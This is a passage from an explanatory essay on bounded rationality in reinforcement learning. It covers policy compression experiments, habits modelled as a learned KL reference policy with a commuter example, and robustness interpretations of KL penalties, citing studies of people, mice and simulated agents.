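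Liu and colleagues note that policy compression with a constant penalty per bit is mathematically equivalent to these economic models. However, the scarce resource may differ. The shopper has to find out what situation she is in. In the key-pressing experiments, people can easily see whether the image is a giraffe or a panda, and the difficulty is remembering which key goes with it. We therefore cannot infer much about how people read insurance documents from how well they remember keys.

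### Compressed policies in the laboratory

Lai and Gershman recruited 200 people online and had them learn, by trial and error, which of three keys to press for each of three images. Everyone did three versions of the task, each with a control block.

In one version, two of the three images each had two keys that always earned the reward, and one of these keys was also the right key for the third image. People preferred the shared key to the equally rewarded alternative, with effects of 0.31 and 0.34 standard deviations for the two images. They earned more and used less complex policies than in the control block, where each image had a single key of its own.

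In another version, one image appeared three times as often as each of the others. When people made mistakes on the two rarer images, they favoured the key that was correct for the common one. The effects here were smaller, at 0.25 and 0.15 standard deviations. The Boltzmann-rational model doesn't predict either preference, and neither does a well-known model that combines reinforcement learning with a separate working memory, because both treat each image independently.

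In the remaining version, two images shared a best key, much as in the example with keys A, B and C. People had two seconds to respond in one block and one second in the other. With the shorter limit, policy complexity fell by half a standard deviation and so did reward. People also pressed the shared key more often for the third image, while the rate of the corresponding mistakes on the other two images did not change. This pattern fits the idea that people fall back on their overall tendencies when they have less time to use the image, and it is hard to explain as a general increase in random error.

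Several variants of policy compression fitted the data about equally well, so the study does not establish whether people work to a fixed trade-off between reward and information, a fixed capacity or a target level of reward. Most people also earned less reward than the frontier allows. Some of the preference for common keys could come from simple repetition, which the theory of habit also predicts.

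With more keys to choose from, people may ignore some of them. Liu and Gershman used six images and seven keys. Six of the keys each earned 1 point for one image and lost 0.18 points for any other, and a "safety" key earned 0.2 points whatever the image. Someone who ignored the images would do best by always pressing the safety key, since any other key would earn less than 0.02 points on average. People had half a second, one second or two seconds to respond. When they had longer, the 75 people included in the analysis had more complex policies, pressed the safety key less often and used more of the keys.

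Policy complexity and the number of keys people used had a correlation of 0.67, partly because someone who uses only N keys cannot have a policy complexity above log₂ N bits. Thirteen of the 75 participants earned clearly less than they would have by always pressing the safety key. A trade-off between reward and simplicity cannot explain this, because that simplest policy would also have earned them more. Liu and Gershman suggest that these people had a poor grasp of what the keys were worth. The analysis leaves out 26 of the 101 recruits because they missed too many deadlines, and time pressure may well have affected these people most.

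Liu and Gershman's simulations give some support to the idea of drawing candidate actions from a default. In a task with 16 situations and 32 actions, a simulated chooser who could consider only a few actions did better by favouring those with high average value across situations than by drawing evenly from all of them. The advantage was largest when policy complexity was low, and it disappeared when the chooser used a statistical method that corrects for drawing some actions too often.

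### How steeply the cost rises

Liu and colleagues doubted the convenient assumption that every bit of information carries the same penalty, and tested it in four experiments. The first varied the pause between trials from zero to two seconds (97 people). Two more varied the number of images, up to six in one and seven in the other (99 and 153 people), and the last varied the pay (119 people). People used more complex policies when the pauses were longer, when there were more images and when the pay was higher.

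The effect of the pause shows that some of the cost is time. More complex policies take longer to carry out, which delays the next trial. Hurrying lets a person fit in noticeably more trials when there is no pause, but makes less difference when there is a two-second pause. Liu and colleagues therefore calculated which complexity would earn the most per second, given how long each person took. People consistently chose less complex policies than this. They did so even in the pay experiment, where each trial lasted exactly 1.5 seconds however fast they responded, so hurrying saved no time. Liu and colleagues conclude that complexity has a mental cost as well as taking more time. Imperfect learning could also leave people short of the best policy, but it would not by itself explain why higher pay made a difference.

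They then compared a mental cost proportional to complexity with one that also has a squared term. The squared term improved the expected log predictive density, a measure of how well a model predicts unseen data, by 28 to 37 units in the first three experiments and by 127 in the pay experiment. This last improvement is the least trustworthy, because possible earnings in the low-pay block varied by less than one cent and the models therefore implied that people should ignore the images. People still used them, so Liu and colleagues assumed that a correct response felt worth 75% as much as in the high-pay block. They also chose the cost models after seeing the data, although they had preregistered the behavioural predictions.

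If the penalty per bit rises with complexity, higher rewards should improve performance less than under a constant penalty per bit, but more than under a fixed limit on complexity. Suppose someone in the four-image task presses the right key 75% of the time, and the rewards are then doubled. Her accuracy should rise to 96% if the penalty per bit is constant, but only to 86% if the total penalty is proportional to the square of complexity. With a fixed limit, it would stay at 75%. A rising penalty also means that a λ estimated in an easy task will be too low for a harder one.

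### More images, same complexity

People learn more slowly and make more mistakes when they have more images to remember. Psychologists call this the set-size effect, and at first it seems to be what a limit on policy complexity should produce.

Gershman and Lai (2021), in *The Reward-Complexity Trade-off in Schizophrenia*, examined the trade-off between reward and policy complexity in existing data from 49 patients, most of them diagnosed with schizophrenia, and 36 healthy controls. Participants learned which of three keys to press for each image in sets of two to six. Patients used less complex policies, but both groups fell on the same curve relating reward to complexity. Gershman and Lai suggest that patients' apparent indifference to reward might therefore be partly a "quasi-rational" choice to make less effort. The shared curve does not establish this. Forgetting which key goes with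 an image lowers both reward and complexity, so two groups that differed only in how often they forgot would probably also fall on the same curve.

In both groups, policy complexity did not rise steadily with the number of images. Gershman and Lai interpret this to mean that people divide a fixed resource among the images, leaving less for each as the number grows.

Fang and Sims (the cognitive scientist, not the economist) object to this kind of explanation in *A computationally rational model of human reinforcement learning*. Using another published data set, they argue that policy complexity alone cannot explain the set-size effect, because the best policy for a larger set is not necessarily more complex. With three images and a different key for each, a perfect policy has a complexity of log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. With six images and three keys, each right for two images, it is still 1.58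 bits. With four images, two of which share a key, it is only 1.5 bits. Policy complexity is an average per trial, so a person penalised only for policy complexity faces the same trade-off with six images as with three and has no reason to do worse.

Fang and Sims propose adding a second cost, representation complexity, which is the information that passes from the senses to the internal representation of the image. A person needs 2.58 bits to keep six images distinct and 1.58 bits to keep three distinct. This would restore the set-size effect, but the cost now depends on how she represents the images, which an experimenter cannot observe as directly as her key presses.

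The objection applies when images share keys. In the set-size experiments by Liu and colleagues, every image had its own key. A perfect policy therefore needs one bit for two images and 2.58 bits for six, so complexity has to rise with the number of images to maintain performance. The success of policy complexity in those experiments does not answer the objection.

### The cost of being undecided

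Policy complexity also treats random behaviour as free. A person who always presses the same key and a person who presses four keys at random both score zero. Garrido-Pérez, Simoens and colleagues (2026), in *Including the Cost of Irreducible Uncertainty in the Policy Compression Framework*, argue that this underestimates the cost of choosing, since the second person has to keep four actions in mind. They propose the cost

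I(S;A) + η H(A|S),

where H(A|S) is the conditional entropy, which measures how unpredictable the action remains once we know the situation, and η is a number from 0 up to but not including 1. The best policy becomes

π\*(a|s) ∝ [P\*(a) exp(Q(s,a)/λ)]^(1/(1−η)),

which is more decisive than before. At η = 0.5, someone who would have pressed the right key 75% of the time in the four-image task presses it 96% of the time.

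Reaction times provide the main support for this. Lai and Gershman found that people with more complex policies responded more slowly, with correlations between 0.51 and 0.67. But complexity alone could not predict the response time on each trial, because in some conditions it rose as people learned while their responses kept getting faster. Lai and Gershman had to add a separate term for the policy's entropy, which falls as people become surer of the right key. Garrido-Pérez and colleagues ask why, if complexity and entropy both slow people down, only one should count as a cost.

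The proposal is so far only theoretical. In a symmetrical task, choices alone could not test it, because P\* is the same for every key and η has exactly the same effect as a smaller λ. The proposal is also hard to reconcile with the sampling argument, because someone who acts on the first candidate that comes to mind does the least work possible, yet behaves unpredictably if her default is spread over many actions.

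*Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning* uses a simpler model, in which response time in a given state is a fixed delay plus a multiple of the policy's KL divergence from the marginal action distribution. Its simulated agents learn to cross a frozen lake with holes in it and to walk along a cliff. They respond quickly in safe, open areas and slowly beside the holes and the cliff edge, where their policy has to be more specific. These response times are predictions to test on people, because the model defines them as a function of the divergence and the paper sets their scale arbitrarily. They usefully show where a person should slow down, which an average over a whole task does not. The trouble with entropy suggests that the predictions are more likely to hold for well-practised behaviour than during learning.

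### Whether bits are the cost

Policy complexity predicts a good deal about how people simplify, but people may not be trying to reduce complexity itself. In the key-pressing tasks, a more complex policy also takes longer to carry out and requires people to remember more. Someone who disliked only the delay, or only the effort of remembering, would often behave as if they were trying to reduce policy complexity.

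A decision can carry little information and still take a lot of mental work. Whether a traffic light is green and whether 8,051 is a prime number are both yes-or-no questions, so neither answer can carry more than one bit, but most people find the second much harder. Lai and Gershman distinguish policy complexity from computational complexity, which is the number of operations needed to reach an answer. Some clinical evidence supports a similar distinction. Gershman and Lai cite one study in which people with schizophrenia were less willing than others to do a task that loads memory, and two in which such patients were no more reluctant than others to switch tasks frequently. They interpret these results as a difference in the cost of storing information, not in the cost of carrying out operations, though they admit that the literature is inconsistent.

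Planning is useful for comparing the two kinds of cost because it involves many operations and little learned material. In *The Efficiency of Human Cognition Reflects Planned Information Processing*, Ho, Abel and colleagues (2020) measured the cost of a plan as its KL divergence from a uniform default, summed over every location the person might think about. Their planner trades this cost off against the rewards, so it works out nearby moves and important doorways in detail and leaves the rest vague. They timed how long 50 people took to make their first move in each of 50 mazes. The predicted planning cost explained 12% of the variation between mazes in average (log) response time, while the number of locations examined by A\*, a standard search algorithm, explained 0.3%.

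This favours measuring cognitive cost in bits rather than operations, but only if people's operations resemble those of A\*. A different search method might have fitted the data better. Twelve per cent also leaves most of the variation unexplained, even though Ho and colleagues chose the mazes to cover a range of predicted costs.

People also do not always avoid complex policies. Lai and Gershman mention evidence that in some games without an explicit reward, people prefer more control over what happens, which requires more complex behaviour. This preference is hard to explain if complexity is a cost, unless the pleasure of control outweighs it.

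Liu and colleagues say that the cognitive cost in their experiments reflects the effort of memorising which key goes with which image, and they call for studies of tasks that depend less on memory. One such study could keep the list of images and keys on the screen throughout. Perfect performance would have the same policy complexity but require almost no memorising. If people then stopped favouring the common keys, they had probably been favouring them to reduce the load on memory.

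## Habit as a learned reference policy

If people still favoured the common keys when the answers were on the screen, they could hardly be doing it to save memory, but they might be doing it out of habit. Psychologists test for habit by outcome devaluation. An experimenter trains a rat to press a lever for food, lets it eat that food until it wants no more, and then gives it the lever again. A rat that was pressing to get the food should now press less. If it presses about as much as before, the pressing is a habit. The experimenter delivers no food during the test, because otherwise the rat could learn from the unwanted food that pressing is no longer worthwhile.

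The equivalent for the commuter would be permanent roadworks that make her usual road slower than the alternative. She has read the notice and believes it, but on Monday she still turns onto her usual road.

Repetition alone does not show a habit, since people also repeat an action because it is still the best one. Perseveration, the tendency to repeat past actions whether or not they earned a reward, is closer to habit. But according to *Active reinforcement learning versus action bias and hysteresis*, habits tend to depend more on the situation than perseveration does. Someone who presses the left key because she has just pressed it, whatever is on the screen, is perseverating. A habit usually has a cue, such as a particular junction.

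A preference for the familiar also differs from habit, because it is a reason to value the road itself. Someone who had travelled the same road for years as a bus passenger would know it well without ever having chosen a turn. If she started driving, a liking for familiar roads would incline her towards it, but habit would not, because she would not yet have a habit of turning there. An observer who mistakes habit for preference will misjudge what a person wants.

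Skill changes what an action achieves. Years of practice may have made the commuter two minutes faster on her usual road, which raises its action value Q. A habit changes the reference policy ρ without changing Q, so a driver with the skill but not the habit would switch roads on the day the usual one stopped being worthwhile.

The devaluation test doesn't show what the rat has stored. According to *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind*, the habitual system in classic theory follows Edward Thorndike's law of effect, by which rewarded actions become more likely. In modern versions, the animal stores the average reward of each action and keeps using that average until experience corrects it. Thorndike also proposed a law of exercise, by which merely performing an action makes it more likely. A reference policy learned from past behaviour is a version of the law of exercise.

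### A reference that follows behaviour

Suppose that each morning the commuter's reference policy moves a tenth of the way towards what she did:

new ρ(a) = 0.9 × old ρ(a) + 0.1 × π(a).

A more realistic rule would use the road she took, but using the day's probabilities removes chance from the results. She starts with no default, so each road has a reference probability of 0.5. Her usual road is six minutes faster, which is worth one unit, and λ is 1. On the first morning she takes it with probability 0.73, and the reference moves to 0.523. On the second she takes it with probability 0.75, and the reference moves to 0.546.

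After some mornings, the roadworks make the other road the faster one by six minutes. The commuter knows this at once, so her action values are correct from the first morning after the change.

| Mornings of practice | Reference for usual road | New road, 1st morning after | 5th morning | 10th morning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 73% | 80% | 86% |
| 10 | 0.70 | 54% | 64% | 74% |
| 20 | 0.83 | 35% | 47% | 61% |
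| 40 | 0.95 | 12% | 20% | 33% |

If the commuter has practised for 20 mornings before the roadworks begin, she at first still takes the slower old road with a probability of about two in three, and the new road becomes the more likely choice only on the seventh morning. With 40 mornings of practice, this happens on the sixteenth. She has no false beliefs and no fondness for the old road. The habit also has less influence when more is at stake. If the new road were 18 minutes faster, the commuter with 20 mornings of practice would take it 80% of the time from the start.

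The rule becomes implausible over longer periods. Because the policy always gives the better road a higher probability than the reference does, that road's reference probability keeps rising towards one. After 250 mornings, the new road's reference probability would be about one in 19 million, and the road would have to save her 100 minutes to have an even chance of being chosen. Real drivers change their route for less, so a modeller needs to keep the reference from becoming so extreme, perhaps with a minimum probability for every road.

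### Perseveration from a limit on complexity

The averaging rule explains how a habit could form but not why an agent would have one. Saving computation is not an obvious reason. Gershman (2020) points out in *Origin of perseveration in the trade-off between reward and complexity* that it is hard to see why looking up a stored habit should take less effort than looking up a stored reward, and the stored reward is more useful.

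His answer is that people have limited room to store a policy, so they compress it. With the effect of frequency written as a separate term, the compressed policy is

π\*(a|s) ∝ exp[Q(s,a)/λ + log P\*(a)],

where P\*(a) is the overall probability of the action across all situations. An action that the person takes often elsewhere gets a bonus here, whatever it earns here.

Modellers had often added a perseveration term and given it whatever weight fitted best. In Gershman's derivation, the weight on log P\*(a) has to be 1. He tested this on 91 people learning which key to press for each image, and on 1,000 people playing an online game in which they reported which way leaves were pointing or moving. When he let the weight vary, it was between 0.5 and 1.5 for 89% of people in the learning task and 96% in the game. A formal comparison favoured fixing it at 1. In both data sets, however, people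 with the simplest policies fell furthest below the reward they could have earned at their level of complexity.

This prediction is more precise than those of most theories of habit, but it concerns repetition across situations rather than persistence after a change. P\* is an average of the best policy for the *present* rewards, so when the rewards change, P\* should change too. The commuter is an extreme case because she faces only one situation, her junction. Her policy complexity is zero whatever she does, so her best policy is to switch to the faster road immediately and take it every day. She would persist only if she estimated P\* from her own past choices and the estimate lagged behind. To fit his data, Gershman estimated P\* with a moving average over five trials, a much shorter memory than a lasting habit requires. Neither task included a devalued outcome, so the results support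 his account of perseveration more than an account of habit.

### Cheap replanning around a default

Piray and Daw offer a different reason for having a default, which is that it makes planning easier. Their model, linear reinforcement learning, applies Todorov's linearly solvable problems to the brain. Its central equation is

exp(v/λ) = M P exp(r/λ).

Here r lists the rewards at the possible goals, and v lists the values of the places on the way. P contains the reference probability of stepping directly from each place to each goal. M, called the default representation, is the brain's stored map of how places connect under the reference policy. Neither M nor P depends on r.

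In the earlier example of the fork, the commuter's reference policy takes her along the usual road with probability 0.8, down the short cut with probability 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, and down the slow branch with probability 0.18. The short cut is worth 2 and the other routes are worth 0. A bakery then opens on the slow branch and makes it worth 3. She keeps the three stored probabilities and changes one reward. At λ = 1, the exponentiated value of the whole problem rises from 1.128 to 0.8 + 0.02 × e² + 0.18 × e³ = 4.563. The fork's share is 82%, so she heads for it on 82% of mornings, up from 29%. She can make this choice at the first junction without first working out which way she would go at the fork.

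An older theory, the successor representation, also stores a map of where an agent is likely to end up, but that map assumes the agent follows its current policy. When the goals change, the policy should change too, which makes the map out of date. The default representation remains usable because it depends on the reference policy instead.

The model reproduces some classic cases of flexible behaviour. In one experiment, rats foraged in a maze with two rewarding end boxes and then received shocks in one of them. On the next trial they avoided the path to that box, although they had not walked it since the shocks. Linear reinforcement learning reproduces this avoidance by changing one entry in r. A new barrier is harder to handle because it changes the map itself, but Piray and Daw show that the agent can make a small correction to M instead of rebuilding it.

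They also find support in grid cells, neurons that fire in a regular pattern as an animal moves through space. The pattern changed when walls forced rats to run back and forth along a hairpin route, but not when rats were trained to run the same route in an open space. We should expect this if the cells represent a map based on a stable default rather than on the animal's current behaviour.

All of this works with a fixed, uniform default. To produce habits, Piray and Daw let the default learn, using a rule much like the commuter's but with a step of 0.01. They trained an agent for 1,000 episodes to reach a goal in one of four connected rooms. The trained agent did better than one with a uniform default when the goal moved within the same room, but when the goal moved to another room, it tended to enter the old room first and did worse. Using the default to explain both habits and a stable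 map creates some tension, because a default that follows behaviour will eventually alter the map as well. Piray and Daw accept that overtraining could gradually alter it, so the stability of the grid cells depends on how slowly the default learns.

The default also affects choice when there is nothing to gain. In Pavlovian-instrumental transfer, a rat first learns that a signal, such as a light, comes with a certain food. Separately, it learns to press one lever for that food and another lever for a different one. When the light comes on, the rat favours the lever for the matching food, although the light doesn't change what either lever delivers. The effect persists in rats that have eaten their fill of both foods. In the model, the light raises the default probability of its food. If no food is worth anything, exp(r/λ) is 1 for every option and the best policy is the reference policy.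 The model likewise predicts that a sated rat in an outcome devaluation test will press the lever at its default rate.

Piray and Daw point out that these biases follow from the KL penalty alone. An agent that learned action values by trial and error, without any map, would also show them under the same penalty. So evidence of habit can support the penalty, but evidence for their theory of planning has to come from the replanning tasks.

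### Defaults built by hiding information

*Information Asymmetry in KL-Regularized RL* (Galashov, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2019) trains an agent's policy together with its reference, or default, policy. This creates a problem if the default has access to all the information the policy has, because the best default is then an exact copy of the policy. The KL divergence is zero in every situation, and the objective reduces to plain reward. In practice the default takes time to match changes in the policy, so the penalty only discourages the agent from moving quickly away from its recent behaviour.

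Their solution is to hide part of the situation from the default. The best default is then the agent's average behaviour over all the situations that look the same without the hidden part, weighted by how often each occurs. Suppose the commuter has an early meeting on one morning in five, and takes the new road on 90% of meeting mornings and 20% of the others. A default that cannot depend on whether she has a meeting settles at a probability of 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.34 for the new road. The KL divergence is 0.69 nats on meeting mornings and 0.05 on the rest, and more experience does not reduce either. If the default could depend on the meeting, it would learn 0.9 and 0.2, and both divergences would fall to zero.

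With the best default policy, the average KL penalty measures how much the agent's actions depend on the information hidden from the default. If everything is hidden, this is policy complexity. If less is hidden, the default can still respond to the information it has.

Galashov and colleagues tried this with simulated bodies that had to walk to targets, push boxes or collect apples. The default usually received information about the body's own joints but not the task, so it could learn how to walk but not where to go. Agents with complex bodies learned considerably faster with this default than with a uniform one when the task rewarded them only for reaching a goal. For simple bodies, or tasks with frequent rewards, the default made little or no difference. In one test with a four-legged body, the KL divergence was low while the body walked between targets and rose sharply near each target,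 where it had to stop and turn.

They also tested agents in a set of three-dimensional video games with 648 possible actions. Even a default policy with no information about the situation helped, by learning that the agent moved forward about 70% of the time and backward about 10%. The benefit disappeared when the agents used a smaller, hand-picked set of actions, presumably because those actions already favoured moving forward.

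These experiments show that a restricted default can help an artificial agent learn, but they do not show that human habits work this way. They do suggest a distinction that the devaluation test does not detect. If the commuter's habit is only slow to update, practice will eventually bring it into line with her diary, but if it cannot take her diary into account, it will still bias her towards the usual road on meeting mornings after years of practice.

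### Learning habits without values

Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig proposed in 2019 that habits need no stored values. In their model, taking an action in a situation strengthens the tendency to take it there again, whatever the outcome. This is nearly the same as the commuter's averaging rule, and Piray and Daw call their own learning rule analogous to it. How a habit forms therefore cannot distinguish the theories, which differ in how the habit affects choice. The KL-penalised model weighs the reference policy against rewards in a single objective, whereas Miller and his colleagues treat habits as a separate system that competes with a goal-directed one for control.

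A system of this kind must measure how surprising each action was. If the reference gave an action a probability of 0.8 and the animal took it, the surprise is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, and the averaging rule raises that probability by a fixed fraction of 0.2. Neuroscientists call this surprise an action prediction error. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, report finding it in mice that had learned to go left or right depending on whether a sound was mostly high or low.

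The researchers measured dopamine, a chemical messenger best known for signalling unexpected rewards, in the tail of the striatum. It rose when the mice moved towards the side opposite the recorded half of the brain. This rise shrank as the mice learned the task and grew again when an unfamiliar noise replaced the usual sound. Dopamine in the tail did not respond significantly to rewards that were larger or smaller than expected, whereas dopamine in another part of the striatum did. Stimulating dopamine release in the tail as the mice made their choice gradually made them more likely to repeat that choice after the same sound. Stimulation after the choice, when the mice learned the outcome, had no such effect.

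An outcome-blind system cannot learn the task by itself. In simulations by Greenstreet and colleagues, it kept choosing left and right at random because it had done so before. Combined with a system that learned from rewards, it sped up learning once the choices had become fairly consistent. Similarly, silencing neurons in the tail of the striatum in mice had no significant effect early in training, and the effect began to grow consistently once the mice were choosing correctly more than 65% of the time. These results are good evidence that mice have a teaching signal for actions that ignores reward. The link to habit in the psychologists' sense is less direct, because it comes from models in which such a signal makes behaviour insensitive to devaluation.

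Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, looks for a similar system in people. She reanalysed seven data sets with 594 participants, who learned which of three keys went with each image. In most versions, every image had one correct key and two wrong ones. Anyone who learns from failure should avoid a wrong key they have already tried for that image. People did this when they had few images to remember. With six images, they no longer reliably avoided the mistake they had made more often, in four of the five data sets that tested that many. In two data sets, late mistakes were more often repeats of that earlier mistake.

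Random error does not explain this, because enough error to hide people's avoidance of past mistakes would also have made them learn much worse than they did. The best-fitting model combined a working memory, which learns at once but forgets and has limited capacity, with a slow process that strengthens the link between an image and whichever key the person pressed, right or wrong. Collins calls this slow process habit-like. On its own it performs at chance, but working memory leads people to press the correct key often enough for the slow process to learn it, and the combination can look like ordinary learning from reward. The same kind of model also fitted best in a version of the task with unreliable feedback, which 34 people completed.

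### An optimum or a separate system

Collins also tried models with policy compression, but they could not reproduce the pattern of errors. This is the most direct evidence here against habit as a way of saving memory. In policy compression, the bonus for a common action is the same for every image, so it does not favour repeating a mistake peculiar to one image. A reference policy learned separately for each image could produce the pattern, but storing it would take as much memory as storing the policy it is meant to simplify. A modeller could therefore keep the KL formula for these data, but would have to give up the claim that habit saves memory.

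Gershman's finding that the perseveration weight is close to 1 supports the optimum, but less strongly than it first appears. He compared a model with a fixed weight to one with a free weight, and neither included a separate working memory. Collins used tasks similar to the one that produced Gershman's key-pressing data, and her results show that leaving out working memory can lead a modeller to attribute its effects to another process.

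The mouse experiments show that habits can have their own teaching signal and brain region, but they do not rule out that animals balance habit against reward optimally. An animal that did so would still need to learn and store its reference policy. Greenstreet and colleagues suggest that the system might hold a compressed default policy.

Another test for an optimum is whether animals perseverate by the right amount. *Dorsal prefrontal cortex drives perseverative behavior in mice* took a model fitted to mouse behaviour and simulated it with different levels of perseveration. The level that earned the most reward was close to the one the mice used. However, the simulated mice could earn more by giving more weight to rewards and updating their estimates of them more slowly, and perseveration then gave no benefit. So the habit was useful only because the mice were learning poorly from rewards.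 It was an optimum if they could not have learned any better, but the simulation does not show that.

If habits compensate for limited memory, people with less working memory should also rely on them more. *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* found little sign of this, with correlations no larger than 0.16 between working-memory capacity and response-time scores on several habit tasks. People with more working memory did plan more in a task that sets planning against stored values (a correlation of 0.41), but relying on stored values differs from repeating past actions. The weak correlations are only moderate evidence against the memory-saving account, since unreliable scores would correlate weakly with any other measure.

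A devaluation test at several levels of stakes would separate the theories more cleanly. In the KL-penalised model, the reference multiplies the odds, so a large enough reward can overcome any habit that leaves the alternative some probability. The commuter with 20 mornings of practice takes her usual road 65% of the time when it is six minutes slower than the alternative, 40% when it is 12 minutes slower and 3% when it is 30 minutes slower. If a separate habitual system instead controlled her choice on half of all mornings, and chose the usual road on 83% of those, she would take that road on at least 42% of mornings, however much slower it was. A habitual system that lost influence as the stakes rose could imitate the KL-penalised model, so errors that levelled off would be stronger evidence than errors that disappeared.

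## Caution as robustness and as constraint

Habit could keep the commuter on her usual road even if she were certain that the new one was faster. Caution often depends on doubt. She may doubt her estimate of how much the new road is worth to her, or her understanding of how it works, such as whether its traffic lights favour her direction in the morning. She may also have no doubts and still refuse to take it because it passes a school at drop-off time, a limit she keeps to however many minutes the road would save.

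A month of reliable journey times should remove the doubts. It should not change her refusal to drive past the school, and it would weaken a habit only slowly, as she began to act on the evidence.

Risk aversion is different again, because it can apply when someone knows the odds exactly. Suppose the commuter knows that a level crossing blocks the new road on half of all mornings. If she avoids the road because she dislikes unpredictable journeys, more information about the odds won't change her choice. Nagengast, Braun and Wolpert (2010), in *Risk-Sensitive Optimal Feedback Control Accounts for Sensorimotor Behavior under Uncertainty*, asked people to steer a randomly drifting virtual ball towards a target. They argue that people respond to the variability of a movement's cost as well as to its average. Such a response does not show that people distrust their understanding of the task.

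### An adversary who alters the rewards

Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, show that a KL penalty is equivalent to hedging against an imagined adversary who changes the rewards. Let Δ(a) be the amount by which the adversary reduces the value of action a, with a negative number meaning an increase. The adversary may choose any reductions that satisfy

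Σ ρ(a) exp(Δ(a)/λ) ≤ 1.

The sum already equals its limit of 1 when the adversary changes nothing, so the adversary can lower the value of one action only by raising that of another. Lowering an action's value by a given amount also uses up more of this limit when the action is more probable under the reference policy.

To find the most that the adversary can take from a policy π, write each term of the sum as π(a) exp(Δ(a)/λ − log [π(a)/ρ(a)]). The average of an exponential is never less than the exponential of the average, so the sum is at least exp(Σ π(a)Δ(a)/λ − KL(π‖ρ)). Since the sum cannot exceed 1, this exponent cannot exceed zero, and therefore

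Σ π(a) Δ(a) ≤ λ KL(π‖ρ).

The adversary reaches this limit by choosing Δ(a) = λ log [π(a)/ρ(a)], which turns the terms of the sum into the probabilities π(a). The worst expected loss is therefore exactly the KL penalty, and the policy that maximises the KL-penalised objective also has the best worst case. *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2014) derived this for a single decision. Brekelmans and colleagues later extended it to sequences of decisions and to other divergences.

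In the three-road example at λ = 1, the commuter's best policy gives the usual, new and scenic roads probabilities of 0.65, 0.33 and 0.015, and the worst-case reductions in their values are −0.20, 0.80 and −1.20. The adversary takes away nearly five of the six minutes that the new road saves and makes the scenic road seven minutes better. Every road is then worth 0.20, so the commuter is indifferent between them. She still does best to keep these proportions, because the adversary would respond to any change. If she took the new road every morning, the adversary could reduce its value by 1.90, making it more than five minutes slower than her estimate for the usual road.

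Her policy is therefore guaranteed to earn at least 0.20 on average if her estimates are wrong in any way that the adversary could have chosen. But the guarantee doesn't cover some ordinary errors. Suppose the new road is worth 0.8 less than she thought, and she was right about the other two. The adversary's sum is then 1.18, which is over the limit, and her policy earns only 0.05. The guarantee covers a disappointment only if another road turns out better than expected. In a simulation by Brekelmans and colleagues, an agent crosses a grid to collect a reward and loses points for stepping in water. Near the reward, the adversary lowers the value of the step towards it and raises the value of the steps towards the water. It seems odd for a cautious agent to prepare for the water being better than it looks.

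We cannot work out what someone fears from her choices alone. Lowering the value of every road by the same amount would not change a commuter's best policy, but it would reduce the value she could count on. Brekelmans and colleagues make a related point about rewarding a policy for its randomness. This produces the same behaviour as a KL penalty with a uniform reference policy, but the adversary corresponding to the randomness reward never lowers a reward.

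The adversary resembles distrust only if the reference policy reflects how much evidence the commuter has about each road. At λ = 1, the most the adversary can subtract from a road's value is −log ρ(a), which is 0.22 for the usual road, 1.90 for the new one and 3.00 for the scenic one. The high limit for the scenic road is reasonable if she rarely takes it because she knows little about it. If she has driven it often and avoids it because it is slow, she should be confident of its value, but the formula still allows for the largest error there. The formula also doesn't account for new evidence. If a month of published journey times should make her less cautious, the modeller needs a separate rule for how those times change λ or ρ.

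### Doubt about how the world works

Grau-Moya and colleagues treat doubt about the world separately, so that evidence can reduce it. Their planner has the usual penalty on actions, with weight λ, and a second parameter, β, for how far it trusts its beliefs. It starts with a belief μ(θ), the probability that the world works in way θ, but it can plan with a biased version of that belief. The bias also incurs a KL penalty. The value of an action becomes

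Q_β(a) = (1/β) log Σ μ(θ) exp(β Q(a,θ)),

and the best policy is proportional to ρ(a) exp(Q_β(a)/λ).

A negative β shifts the planner's belief towards the worst case, and a positive β shifts it towards the best case. As β approaches zero, the value approaches the plain average under the original belief.

Suppose the commuter thinks the lights on the new road are equally likely to favour her, making the road worth 2, or not, making it worth 0. The road's average value is still 1, and the other roads and λ = 1 are unchanged.

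| β | Belief that the lights favour her | Value of the new road | Probability of taking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| −∞ | 0 | 0 | 15% |
| −1 | 0.12 | 0.57 | 24% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.88 | 1.43 | 43% |
| ∞ | 1 | 2.00 | 58% |

Once the commuters have learned how the lights work, they all behave alike, whatever their β. They take the new road 58% of the time if the lights favour them and 15% if they don't, because they have no doubt left for β to amplify. The penalty on actions still applies. In principle, β can therefore be distinguished from the parameter that sets this penalty, since only the effect of β should fade with evidence.

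The level crossing is known to block the road on half of mornings, so there is no such doubt, β has no effect, and the road is worth its average. A risk-averse commuter would apply the same formula to the outcomes themselves. With β at −1, she would value a road that is worth 2 on half of mornings and 0 on the rest at 0.57, however many times she had driven it.

The treatment of beliefs follows work by the economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent, who brought robust control into economics. Robust control is the engineering of controllers that work even when the model of the system is somewhat wrong. Hansen and Sargent's decision-maker has a model but judges each plan by the worst that could happen under models close to it, as measured by KL divergence. Ortega and Braun show that the strict worst-case planning of robust control is the limit as β goes to minus infinity, with no penalty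 on actions. They also point out that Hansen and Sargent's decision-maker always picks the plan with the best value, whereas a bounded person's choice remains partly random.

Randomness in an agent's own actions can also give it a reason to be careful. Grau-Moya and colleagues simulated an agent crossing a grid that contained holes and some tiles whose effects it did not know. When the penalty on actions was high, the agent chose wide corridors, because a random step in a narrow one could take it into a hole. A pessimistic agent chose the wide corridor without unknown tiles, and an optimistic agent chose the one with them. When the penalty was low, both agents used narrow corridors, but the pessimistic agent still avoided the unknown tiles. Similarly, a driver may leave a large gap because she distrusts her own steering rather than her knowledge of the road.

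Pessimism can also last longer than it should, because an agent that never steps on an unknown tile doesn't learn what the tile does. In the same simulations, optimistic agents collected more information, although strong optimism made them persist with bad plans at the start. If commuters were too pessimistic about untried routes before the London Underground strike, as Larcom and his colleagues suggest, their usual behaviour would have given them little chance to discover this.

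### Doubt in the laboratory

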